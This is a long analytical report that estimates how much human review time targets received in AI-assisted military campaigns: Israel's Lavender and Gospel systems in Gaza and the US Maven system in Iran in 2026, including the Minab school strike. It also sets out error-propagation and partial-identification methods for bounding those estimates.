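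### How 20 seconds and several hours can both be true

Assuming a staff of 300, the targeting directorate spent an estimated 3.5 person-hours per target in October 2023. The 20 seconds in B.'s testimony doesn't contradict this estimate, because the two figures describe different work.

The directorate's average covers targets of every kind, whereas B. checked only people marked by Lavender. A Gospel file on a tunnel or rocket store may take hours to prepare. However, the Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that estimates from several algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could then query. A Gospel target could therefore have started with a Lavender score.

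B. was also describing only one step. He said a man who passed his check could be bombed "subject to an examination of collateral damage", and someone still had to choose a weapon and assign an aircraft. The academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, say the more careful analysis comes after the software's recommendation. Lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then receive the recommendation in a "target room", and according to Mimran they sometimes reject it. If so, the work on each target took more than 20 seconds, even for the people B. approved.

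Abraham's sources give reasons to doubt that the later steps added much review for junior militants. They said software estimated how many civilians were in a house by taking its prewar number of residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left, so a house with ten residents in a half-empty district was counted as holding five people. In earlier wars, staff had spent a lot of time checking who was inside. The military replied that it examines each target individually.

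The two figures may also concern different people. B. served in a target operation room after the military called him up in October 2023, and neither report places him in the directorate. Even if he did work there, his 20 seconds per target would be compatible with an average of 3.5 hours. If the directorate had spent only 20 seconds on each of half the 423 daily targets, it would have used just over one of its assumed 1,500 person-hours a day, leaving about seven hours for each of the other targets (own arithmetic).

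Some of the evidence still conflicts. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from these systems. B.'s "stamp of approval" would satisfy that rule, but not the directive that analysts verify each target independently, unless someone else had already verified the target. Abraham's sources said that nobody was required to. Either the sources or the military are wrong about this, or they are describing different units or periods.

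### Why 10 per cent of 37,000 is not a reliable number

The 90 per cent accuracy found in the test of Lavender and the figure of 37,000 may both be accurate reports of what the officers said, but it is doubtful that they refer to the same list. Multiplying 37,000 by the implied 10 per cent error rate, to get 3,700 people wrongly marked, assumes that they do. A paper in the journal F1000Research included this calculation, which its authors later withdrew.

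The error rate comes from one sample, taken about two weeks into the war at whatever threshold then applied. The 37,000 figure is a peak, and it depended on where officers set the threshold. Sylvia (2025) points out that a high threshold reduces deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Suppose the sample came from a list of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were wrongly marked. Suppose also that lowering the threshold added 27,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30 per cent were wrongly marked. The full list would contain 9,100 errors, about 25 per cent (own arithmetic, all inputs assumed). If the sample instead came from a broader list than the one that reached 37,000, the true number of errors could be below 3,700.

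It is also unclear what counted as an error. Abraham first describes the sample as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and later describes the 10 per cent as people who did not belong to its military wing. A police officer working for the Hamas government might be a correct identification under the first description but an error under the second. B. said that Lavender marked police and civil defence workers when it was set broadly.

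Some mistakes may not have appeared in the sample. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and forces then bombed that man at home. A reviewer checking whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas could have found the record correct even though someone else was carrying the phone by the time of the attack.

Random variation in the sample adds a smaller uncertainty. Assuming the sample contained 300 people, the standard error of a 10 per cent rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent range would be about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000 (own arithmetic). This range covers only random sampling variation, so it would be too narrow if the threshold or the definition changed.

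The figure of 206 person-hours also combines two reported numbers, and B. may not have been making 20-second checks when the list was at its longest. The result is more robust because it estimates the labour such checks would need, whoever was on the list. Halving the list to 18,500 gives 103 person-hours, and doubling it to 74,000 gives 411, still only about two days' work for 20 officers (own arithmetic).

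## Iran 2026: a thousand targets in one day

At 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its part of a joint air campaign with Israel against Iran. According to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Dividing one day's staff hours by that number gives a misleading estimate of review time per target, because US forces did not keep up that pace and had prepared many of the targets long before that day.

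### The first day and the campaign average

CENTCOM, which ran the American campaign, regularly announced new totals. Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives more than 1,250 targets for the first 48 hours, and Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, gives more than 1,700 for the first 72. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, put the total at nearly 2,000 shortly before the 100-hour mark, according to Israel National News. The ten-day total comes from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026). The last three totals come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (6 April 2026). The last two columns of the table are this report's calculations.

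| Time since the start | Announced total | Added since the previous total | Daily rate since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | Over 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| 72 hours | Over 1,700 | 450 | 450 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 300 | 257 |
| 10 days | Over 5,000 | 3,000 | 514 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 29 days | Over 11,000 | 5,000 | 313 |
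| 38 days | Over 13,000 | 2,000 | 222 |

US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day over the 38 days, about a third of the first day's count. At the first day's rate, they would have struck 38,000 targets instead of 13,000 (own arithmetic). The single-day rates are rough because CENTCOM rounded its totals. For example, if the first day's true total was 1,100, the second day's may have been only 150.

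CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes the changes in pace mainly to weapons and aircraft. US forces probably slowed after the first day to save long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. They sped up between days 7 and 10, once they had weakened Iran's air defences enough to fly over much of the country and drop cheaper bombs. After that they settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Staff were probably also adding targets more slowly by then, since the original list was running out and new targets take time to identify, validate and develop. The pace after day 10 may therefore partly reflect how fast staff could check new targets. Because CSIS attributes the earlier changes to other causes, a higher strike rate is not in itself evidence of faster review.

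CENTCOM has not published the number of people who reviewed targets. Cooper's figure of more than 50,000 troops covers the whole operation. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolated this from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and included staff across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. Neither number can be used for S. If we assume that 100 reviewers worked ten hours a day and spent half of that time on review, each target would have had 30 person-minutes on the first day, two person-hours on the second and 88 person-minutes at the campaign average (own arithmetic).

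It is also uncertain what CENTCOM counted as one target. Cooper said his forces had used more than 2,000 munitions on the first 2,000 or so targets, or about one each, whereas the coalition against the Islamic State had released about two per target in its first ten months. CENTCOM may have counted each building in a compound as a separate target. If so, reviewers could have covered several targets with one file, and they would have had more time per site than per target.

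The total of 13,000 also leaves out later attacks. An April ceasefire ended the campaign, but The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) reports that US forces have carried out limited, unannounced airstrikes since early September.

### Two years of preparation and one day of strikes

On 2 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets (The Washington Times, 2026). CSIS writes that US forces spent the first day working from CENTCOM's long-standing target list. Much of the human work on those targets therefore took place before the war, and the staff hours of 28 February do not include it.

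If the 1,000 targets were prepared over two years (an assumed period), the average was about 1.4 a day. The same 100 reviewers would then have supplied 365,000 person-hours of review, or 365 per target. Dividing only the first day's hours by 1,000 gives half a person-hour per target, which would understate the total review time 730-fold (own arithmetic).

The true factor is probably smaller, since the list almost certainly held more than the first day's targets. CSIS thinks the original list was running out around day 10, by which time US forces had struck more than 5,000 targets. If the list held 5,000, two years of work would be 73 person-hours per target, or 146 times the first-day figure (own arithmetic). Some of those 5,000 were probably ships and missile launchers that staff found after the war began. The factor would also be smaller if most of the files were only months old, or if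 the reviewers had spent part of the two years on other countries.

The estimate of half a person-hour covers only the final checks on the day of the attack, and adding it to 365 person-hours of earlier work would hardly change the total. But an hour spent on a file in 2024 can't replace an hour spent the night before the attack, when reviewers can check what has changed since.

Some of the final review took place in the days before the war. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for finalising targets. If staff finalised the 1,000 targets over three days (assumed), the 100 reviewers would have had 90 person-minutes per target (own arithmetic).

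Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that drawing up lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. If "several" means five and the list had 1,000 targets, that is 0.3 seconds per target (own arithmetic). Nobody can read a file that fast, so the minutes must mainly be the time the software took to sort and match targets already in its database. They don't include the reviews before and after.

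Once the original list ran low, preparation and attack fell within the same few weeks, so dividing daily staff hours by daily targets makes more sense for this period than for the first day. At 313 targets a day, the 100 reviewers would have had about 96 person-minutes per target (own arithmetic). Some of these targets may have been old, however. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can read damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, and those lists could include sites that forces had already struck.

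### A strike every 103 seconds

Sandboxx, a military news site, calculated during the second week that American and Israeli forces had struck a target every 103 seconds on average. A reader could easily mistake this interval between strikes for the time someone had to review each target.

Sandboxx's figure of one target every 103 seconds doesn't match its totals. It counted more than 6,400 targets over ten days, which is about 640 a day, or one every 135 seconds. The 103-second figure matches the rate it gave, 840 a day. At that rate, 6,400 targets would take about 7.6 days (own arithmetic), so the writer may have used a shorter period for part of the count or mistyped a digit.

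The true interval may still have been shorter than 103 seconds. Sandboxx noted that the Israeli figures left out the weekend. Its total implies only about 1,400 Israeli targets in ten days, but CSIS reports that Israel struck more than 750 on the first day. CSIS also cites Pentagon officials for a combined total of more than 15,000 targets by day 14, or one every 81 seconds (own arithmetic).

| Count | Targets | Period | Average interval |
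|---|---|---|---|
| US, first day | 1,000 | 1 day | 86 seconds |
| US, ten days | 5,000 | 10 days | 173 seconds |
| US, whole campaign | 13,000 | 38 days | 253 seconds |
| US and Israel, as Sandboxx counted | 6,400 | 10 days | 135 seconds |
| US and Israel, Pentagon total | 15,000 | 14 days | 81 seconds |

The intervals in the table are this report's own calculations. They don't measure review time, because two countries' staffs were working in parallel on targets that may have been in their files for years. If we assume that 100 people across both militaries were reviewing at any given moment, an interval of 135 seconds would allow 3.75 person-hours per target (own calculation).

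### Eighty approvals an hour

One US officer who has used Maven gave more direct evidence of review speed. He said in Bloomberg's earlier reporting on the software that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

At 80 an hour, 1,000 approvals take 12.5 officer-hours, about one long shift for one person. At 30 an hour, the rate without Maven, they take 33.3 officer-hours, so three officers could have finished them in a day (own arithmetic). Final approval was therefore unlikely to have limited the number of strikes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the first day's tempo as "unachievable by humans alone". If that is right, the difficulty must lie in other work, such as collecting intelligence, choosing weapons and coordinating aircraft.

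Even for that work, the claim is open to doubt. RUSI adds that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history. But the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 used about 665 guided munitions a day for 30 days, while Cooper's figures imply about 480 munitions a day over the first 100 hours in Iran (this report's calculation). The comparison is imperfect because aircrews and ground controllers chose many of the 2003 aimpoints during the flight, and because the rate on the first day in Iran was well above the 100-hour average.

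The officer's 45 seconds may not include much review. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery specialist who clicked "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had marked them. An officer working this way is confirming the software's suggestions, though other staff may have checked the same targets before or after him. Neither account shows that CENTCOM's officers worked at that speed in 2026.

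Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS quotes an unnamed intelligence official from her book as saying that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both accounts come from Manson, so they do not confirm each other.

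The figure of 5,000 targets a day is a capacity, the most that Maven could process, and "process" could mean detecting, nominating or approving a target. US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day in Iran, about 7 per cent of that figure. No published evidence shows that Maven sent 5,000 targets a day to reviewers. If it had, the 100 assumed reviewers would have had six person-minutes for each target (own arithmetic).

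The Army's goal for Maven is higher still. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency was developing Maven's image recognition, described a vision of units making 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At 45 seconds per decision, that would keep 12.5 officers continuously busy (own arithmetic). Whitworth also said that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes. This is elapsed time, so the labour could have fallen by more or less.

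### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports that the attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, while Klare puts the death toll at over 170. The building stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility.

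The mistake was years old. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a finding by The New York Times that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery taken seven years before the attack would date from early 2019, when the play markings were already visible. The imagery may have been older than reported, or analysts may have missed what it showed.

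A long-standing target like this one could have received hundreds of hours of work and still been wrong. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of the missing step, in which staff should corroborate the intelligence and assess the target and any civilians there "as near real time as possible". Spending 15 minutes on a recent image of each of 1,000 targets would take 250 person-hours, or half a day's review time for the 100 assumed reviewers. Checking a list of 5,000 this way once a year would take them two and a half days. If a proper check took four hours per target, the same list would take them 40 days a year (own arithmetic, all inputs assumed), which is a serious commitment but feasible over two years of preparation.

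Some evidence suggests that people asked for such checks. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN in July 2026 that officials had disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on Iranian targets. According to another CNN report, carried by the American broadcaster KEYT, CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

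The role of AI is disputed. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI also attributes the error to people who failed to keep the data up to date. Six months after the Times report, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform of how the US military protects civilians.

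These accounts are compatible. The site was already mislabeled when it went into Maven, where it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. This required no new software error, but Maven could still have contributed if staff skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. Since the attack, Palantir has added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was possible, but not that it would have caught the school's wrong label.

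In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. The mission found that the United States acted "recklessly" and knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, according to the Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. It attributed this to a failure to update the information on the school and confirm that it was a military objective. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

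The Pentagon's findings remain secret, so the account of its inquiry relies on unnamed officials who said they could share only part of what they knew. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. CENTCOM had not published the report by late November, according to Lebanon24's *تقرير أميركي*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic.

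### From ten civilian-harm staff to one

The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less risky ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. That implies fewer than about 200 before the cuts (own arithmetic). CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

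These estimates assume 12-hour days spent entirely on review. Ten people working on the day itself could have given each of the first day's 1,000 targets about seven minutes, and one person could have given each 43 seconds. If we also assume that the team received the list two weeks before the attack, ten people would have had about 100 minutes per target, and one person would have had about ten. In those two weeks, one person reviewing only the 100 targets closest to homes, schools and hospitals could have spent about an hour and 40 minutes on each (own arithmetic).

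No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed both the staff cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Even with the other nine posts restored, the team would not have reviewed the site if planners had still not sent it the target. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

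## How wide the error ranges are

The main estimates for the five campaigns range from 30 person-minutes per target to 36 person-hours per aimpoint. Each depends on assumed inputs, so the errors are large. In the table, "r" marks a number that a source reported or that follows directly from reported totals, and "a" marks an assumed one. The labour figures are this report's own calculations.

| Case | Volume per day | Staff | Hours × review share | Labour per target | Assumption most likely to fail |
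|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 663 aimpoints struck (r) | 2,000 (r) | 12 × 1 (a) | 36 person-hours | All 2,000 people worked only on targets |
| Iraq and Syria, first ten months | 25 targets struck (r) | 50 (r) | 12 × 1 (a) | 24 person-hours | Strike cells did all the review and nothing else |
| Gaza, May 2021, targeting directorate | 100 new targets (r) | 300 (a) | 10 × 0.5 (a) | 15 person-hours | Staff spent half their time on review |
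| Gaza, October 2023, targeting directorate | 423 targets struck (r) | 300 (r) | 10 × 0.5 (a) | 3.5 person-hours | The directorate reviewed every target struck |
| Gaza, October 2023, lawyers | 478 targets struck (r) | 100 (r) | 12 × 0.5 (a) | 75 person-minutes | All 100 lawyers reviewed targets in Gaza |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 targets struck (r) | 100 (a) | 10 × 0.5 (a) | 30 person-minutes | The review took place that day |
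| Iran, 38 days | 342 targets struck (r) | 100 (a) | 10 × 0.5 (a) | 88 person-minutes | There were 100 reviewers |

These results should not be used to rank the campaigns, because the rows count different kinds of staff and target. The 2003 figure includes the hours of everyone in an air operations centre, even the people who planned refuelling flights, while the 75 minutes for Gaza covers only lawyers. Nobody has published the number of reviewers for Iran. On the first day, 30 reviewers would have had 9 person-minutes per target and 1,000 would have had 5 person-hours (own arithmetic), so the 30 minutes in the table only illustrates the method.

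Comparing two campaigns by the same military is safer, since any unknown that is the same in both cancels out. Airwars gives a little under 20 targets a day for the 52-day American campaign against the Houthis in Yemen in 2025. If the same reviewers worked the same hours in both campaigns, labour per target fell about 18-fold from Yemen to Iran, however many reviewers there were (own arithmetic).

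### Why the errors are factors

The formula for T multiplies three inputs and divides by a fourth, so if any one of them is off by some factor, T is off by the same factor. If an estimate of 100 lawyers is uncertain by a factor of 3, the true number could be from about 33 to 300. A range of "plus or minus 200 per cent" would be wrong here because its lower end would be minus 100 lawyers, which is impossible.

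The textbook rule for products and quotients, given in the University of Groningen's *Error propagation*, is to square the relative errors, add the squares and take the square root. This requires the errors to be uncorrelated. NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, gives a general version of the rule and notes that it is based on a first-order approximation. The approximation works well for errors of a few per cent but not for errors as large as the ones in this estimate. With errors of 200 per cent in staff and review share, 50 per cent in volume and 30 per cent in hours, the rule gives 75 minutes plus or minus 217, a range that starts below zero (own arithmetic).

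Logarithms solve the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln T = ln S + ln h + ln f − ln V

If F is the error factor of the result, and each input has its own factor, then

(ln F)² = (ln F_S)² + (ln F_h)² + (ln F_f)² + (ln F_V)²

An error in volume (V) affects the error range in the same way as an error in staff, because squaring the logarithmic term removes volume's minus sign.

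Splitting an estimate into parts can also make it more accurate. A course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) starts with a guess that US oil imports were between a million and a trillion barrels a year. After estimating the components separately, it expects an error of no more than a factor of 10, and the result was within 10 per cent of the true value. The method helps only if the estimator knows more about the parts than about the whole. For military review, the estimator knows more about the volume, but hardly more about the review share.

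### The 75-minute estimate in full

The estimate for Israel's military lawyers in October 2023 is 100 × 12 × 0.5 / 478, or 75 lawyer-minutes per target. The error factors below are all assumed. The factor for volume is fairly small because militaries publish totals, but accounts still differ. For Israel's first day of strikes on Iran in 2026, Airwars uses an announced total of 500 targets, while CSIS reports more than 750, about 1.5 times as many.

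| Input | Central value | Error factor | Range | Squared logarithm | Share of total | Combined factor if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 3 | 33 to 300 | 1.207 | 46% | 3.3 |
| Review share | 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 to 1.5 | 1.207 | 46% | 3.3 |
| Volume | 478 | 1.5 | 319 to 717 | 0.164 | 6% | 4.8 |
| Hours | 12 | 1.3 | 9.2 to 15.6 | 0.069 | 3% | 5.0 |
| All four | 75 minutes | – | 15 minutes to 6.4 hours | 2.647 | 100% | – |

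The squared logarithms add up to 2.647, and the square root of that is 1.627. The combined factor is e to the power of 1.627, or about 5.1. Dividing and multiplying 75 minutes by 5.1 gives a range of 15 minutes to 6.4 hours (own arithmetic; the percentages are rounded).

Multiplying the four factors together instead gives a combined factor of about 18 and a range of 4 minutes to 22 hours. That range would be right only if every input were wrong by its full factor in the same direction. If each input independently had a 2.5 per cent chance of being that far off in the unfavourable direction, the chance of all four being so would be about one in 2.6 million (own arithmetic).

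The upper end of 6.4 hours is too high because it allows for staff spending 150 per cent of their working time on review. Limiting the review share to 1, twice its central value, lowers the upper end to about 5 hours (own arithmetic). The lower end does not change.

Each input range is a 95 per cent range, meaning that the true value is judged to have a 95 per cent chance of lying inside it. According to LibreTexts' *Propagation of Uncertainty*, uncertainties must all be in the same form before they are combined. If the logarithms of the inputs follow a normal distribution, the result is also a 95 per cent range. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Risk Guesstimation from Factor Ranges*, products of many factors should approach that pattern, but this estimate has only four inputs and two of them dominate. If each input range had only a 68 per cent chance of containing the true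 value, a 95 per cent range for the result would span a factor of about 24 either way, from 3 minutes to 30 hours (own arithmetic).

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for staff and review share. A broad count of legal personnel includes people who rarely see a target, so if S is too high, the average f is probably too low for those who do review targets. Such errors partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs would reduce the combined factor from 5.1 to 3.3. But if the military called up extra lawyers to deal with a backlog of targets, both inputs could be higher than assumed. A correlation of +0.5 raises the factor to 7.1, and a perfect positive correlation raises it to 9.5, for a range of 8 minutes to 12 hours (own arithmetic, ignoring the limit on f).

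### Which facts would narrow the range

The staff figure and the review share each account for about 46 per cent of the squared-log uncertainty, and the number of targets accounts for about 6 per cent. Knowing the exact number of targets would therefore narrow the range only slightly, to between 16 minutes and 6.1 hours. Knowing the exact staff figure would narrow it to between 23 minutes and 4.2 hours, and knowing both the staff figure and the review share would narrow it to between 46 minutes and 2 hours (own arithmetic).

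New strike totals usually make even less difference. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that US forces had struck more than 7,800 targets in Iran by 18 March. Counting the period as 18 days instead of 19 changes the daily rate by about 5 per cent (own arithmetic), and neither figure helps to estimate the number of reviewers.

Rejected targets could matter more, because lawyers spend time on them too. Ynet's *IDF* reports that during a later expansion of the Gaza campaign, the approval process disqualified hundreds of potential targets over proportionality concerns. If lawyers had rejected 900 targets on top of the 11,000 struck by 1 November 2023, volume would have been 8 per cent higher. If forces had attacked only half of the targets that lawyers reviewed, volume would have been twice as high, outside the assumed range. An error factor of 2 for volume would still raise the combined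 factor only from 5.1 to 5.6 (own arithmetic).

The review share has the least evidence of any input, and a factor of 3 may be too optimistic. With a factor of 10, the lower end of the range would fall from 15 minutes to under 6 (own arithmetic). The most useful single disclosure would be the total hours lawyers logged on target review, because it would replace the estimates of staff, hours and review share.

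### Counting the wrong people or the wrong targets

The range of 15 minutes to 6.4 hours allows for doubt about the size of a known group and how its members spent their day, but not about whether it is the right group to count. An Israeli official told Ynet that "thousands of IDF officers" plan and approve targets. Replacing the 100 lawyers with 2,000 officers (assumed) gives 25 person-hours per target (own arithmetic), about four times the top of the range. Both results could be correct, since the lawyers' figure measures legal advice and the officers' figure measures planning and approval of every kind.

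Drone crews show how hard it can be to decide who counts as a reviewer. In Newsweek's account of Israeli drone operations, one crew member operates the camera and weapon, another commands the mission, and a third monitors the process. Anyone on the communications link can abort the strike. If such a crew watches a target for 20 minutes (assumed), its three members add one person-hour of labour for that target (own arithmetic) but no legal review.

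The US Army's 20-person targeting cell also relied on outsiders. Probasco reports that at least 21 software and AI companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop Maven. Assuming that 21 companies each supplied five engineers, the engineers and the cell together would total 125 people, more than six times the size of the cell alone (own arithmetic).

The volume figures also leave unclear what counts as one target. On 31 October 2023 Israel attacked Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander in Jabaliya. The IDF reported that the strike killed many other fighters, destroyed his compound and brought down other buildings. Its total of 11,000 targets does not show whether this attack counted as one target or several. A lawyer might have reviewed the man, the compound and the tunnels beneath it in a single file.

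### Bounds without a distribution

When data cannot determine a single answer, economists can use partial identification, which gives the set of values compatible with the data and with assumptions people find believable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Counting the wrong staff is an identification problem, so a more exact headcount does not fix it.

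The usual procedure is to begin with weak assumptions. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the analysis starts from what the data alone can show, and stronger assumptions may lead to a single value, but that is not the goal. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that this approach keeps the assumptions transparent, because readers can see how much each one tightens the bounds. The next table applies it to the Gaza lawyers, with each new row adding to the earlier assumptions. The results are this report's own calculations and assume that at least 423 targets a day entered legal review.

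| Assumption added | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 lawyers (the whole corps, as reported in 2015), working up to 24 hours a day | 0 | 57 hours |
| At most 136 lawyers, as officials reported in December 2023 | 0 | 7.7 hours |
| No more than 16 hours' work a day on average | 0 | 5.1 hours |
| At least 20 lawyers spending 1.2 hours a day each on targets, and at most 846 targets a day | 1.7 minutes | 5.1 hours |

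The figures in the table don't depend on how likely any value is. The upper bound falls quickly because the limits on staff and working hours are easy to defend. The lower bound stays at zero unless we assume a minimum review time, and no public source gives one. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

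The same reasoning applies if a military releases only some of its records. Let z = 1 for a target whose record is public and z = 0 for one whose record is secret. The share of all targets that received at least five minutes is

P(at least 5 min) = P(at least 5 min | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + P(at least 5 min | z = 0) × P(z = 0)

Suppose records are public for 60 per cent of targets, and 70 per cent of those targets received at least five minutes of review. The secret records could all show reviews under five minutes, or none could, so the overall share is between 42 and 82 per cent (own arithmetic, inputs assumed). An analyst could get a single figure of 70 per cent by assuming that secret records resemble public ones. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. This one would be especially weak because the military chooses what to release, as it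 did with the file on the house in Khan Younis.

An upper bound can be useful even when the lower bound is zero. For example, a claim that lawyers spent an average of ten hours on each target in October 2023 would be incompatible with the officials' own staff figures. Some researchers nevertheless object that bounds this wide are useless. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later dismissed the resulting error values as too large to be useful.

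### What an average hides

Even an exact value of T would not show how reviewers divided their time among targets. A mean of 10 minutes could result from spending 10 minutes on every target, or from spending 20 seconds on 90 per cent of targets and 97 minutes on the other 10 per cent. In the second case, 478 targets would take about 80 person-hours a day, of which the 430 quick checks would take only 2.4. The typical target would get 20 seconds, one-thirtieth of the mean (own arithmetic).

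Records of individual reviews would show which pattern was closer to the truth, but the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* notes that the IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews took. If reviews had a maximum length, the average limits how uneven the times could have been. Assuming that no target received more than five hours, a mean of 75 minutes implies that at least 24 per cent of targets received more than five minutes, and a mean of 15 minutes lowers that minimum to about 3 per cent (own arithmetic). In both cases, most targets could still have received very short reviews.

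### Surges

Uneven arrivals can have the same effect even when reviewers try to treat every target alike. With 100 lawyers working 12-hour shifts spread evenly over the day, 50 are on duty at any time. If they spend half their time on targets, they supply 25 lawyer-hours of review every hour. At one hour per target, they can complete 600 reviews a day, more than the 478 that arrive.

If half of the 478 targets arrive within three hours, the lawyers have only 75 hours of review time for 239 targets. That is about 19 minutes each if commanders will not wait. If the lawyers take an hour on each target instead, they finish 75 and leave 164 in the queue, the last of which waits more than six hours for its review to begin. The daily average is 75 minutes in either case (own arithmetic, arrival pattern assumed).

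A surge can also last a whole day, as it did in Lebanon in September 2024. If Israel had followed the first day's 1,600 targets with six days at the later rate of 280, the mean for the week would have been 469 a day, close to the rate in Gaza. A legal staff supplying 600 hours of review a day would have had an average of 77 minutes per target over the week, but only 22.5 minutes on the first day, which accounts for almost half of the week's targets (own arithmetic; the staff is hypothetical). Lawyers could have spent longer only on targets that they had cleared in advance.

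## What review time can and cannot show about quality

Critics of fast targeting often argue that reviews were inadequate because an adequate review takes longer than the time available for each target. Christopher Elliott makes this kind of argument when he says that Israel had too few lawyers on duty. The conclusion follows only if the estimate of the time available is an upper limit and the estimate of the time needed is a minimum that a defender of the military would accept. A central estimate of the time available isn't enough, because reviewers may have had several times as long.

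### The most time available and the least time needed

Let U be the upper limit on the average time per target, and M the minimum time for an adequate review. If a share a of the targets received at least M each, those reviews alone took an average of a × M per target, which can't be more than U. Therefore

a ≤ U / M

If U is 20 minutes and M is an hour, reviewers could have given at most a third of the targets an adequate review. If U is larger than M, the formula sets no limit, and anywhere from none to all of the targets could have had an adequate review.

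The previous section calculated an upper limit of 5.1 hours per target for Israel's lawyers in October 2023, so the argument fails unless an adequate legal review takes longer than that. We can't calculate a limit for Iran because nobody has published the number of reviewers, but we can for CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which had one member left. Working for 24 hours without a break, that person could have spent five minutes each on at most 288 of the first day's 1,000 targets (own arithmetic). This limit applies only to one team on one day, and other staff may also have estimated civilian harm.

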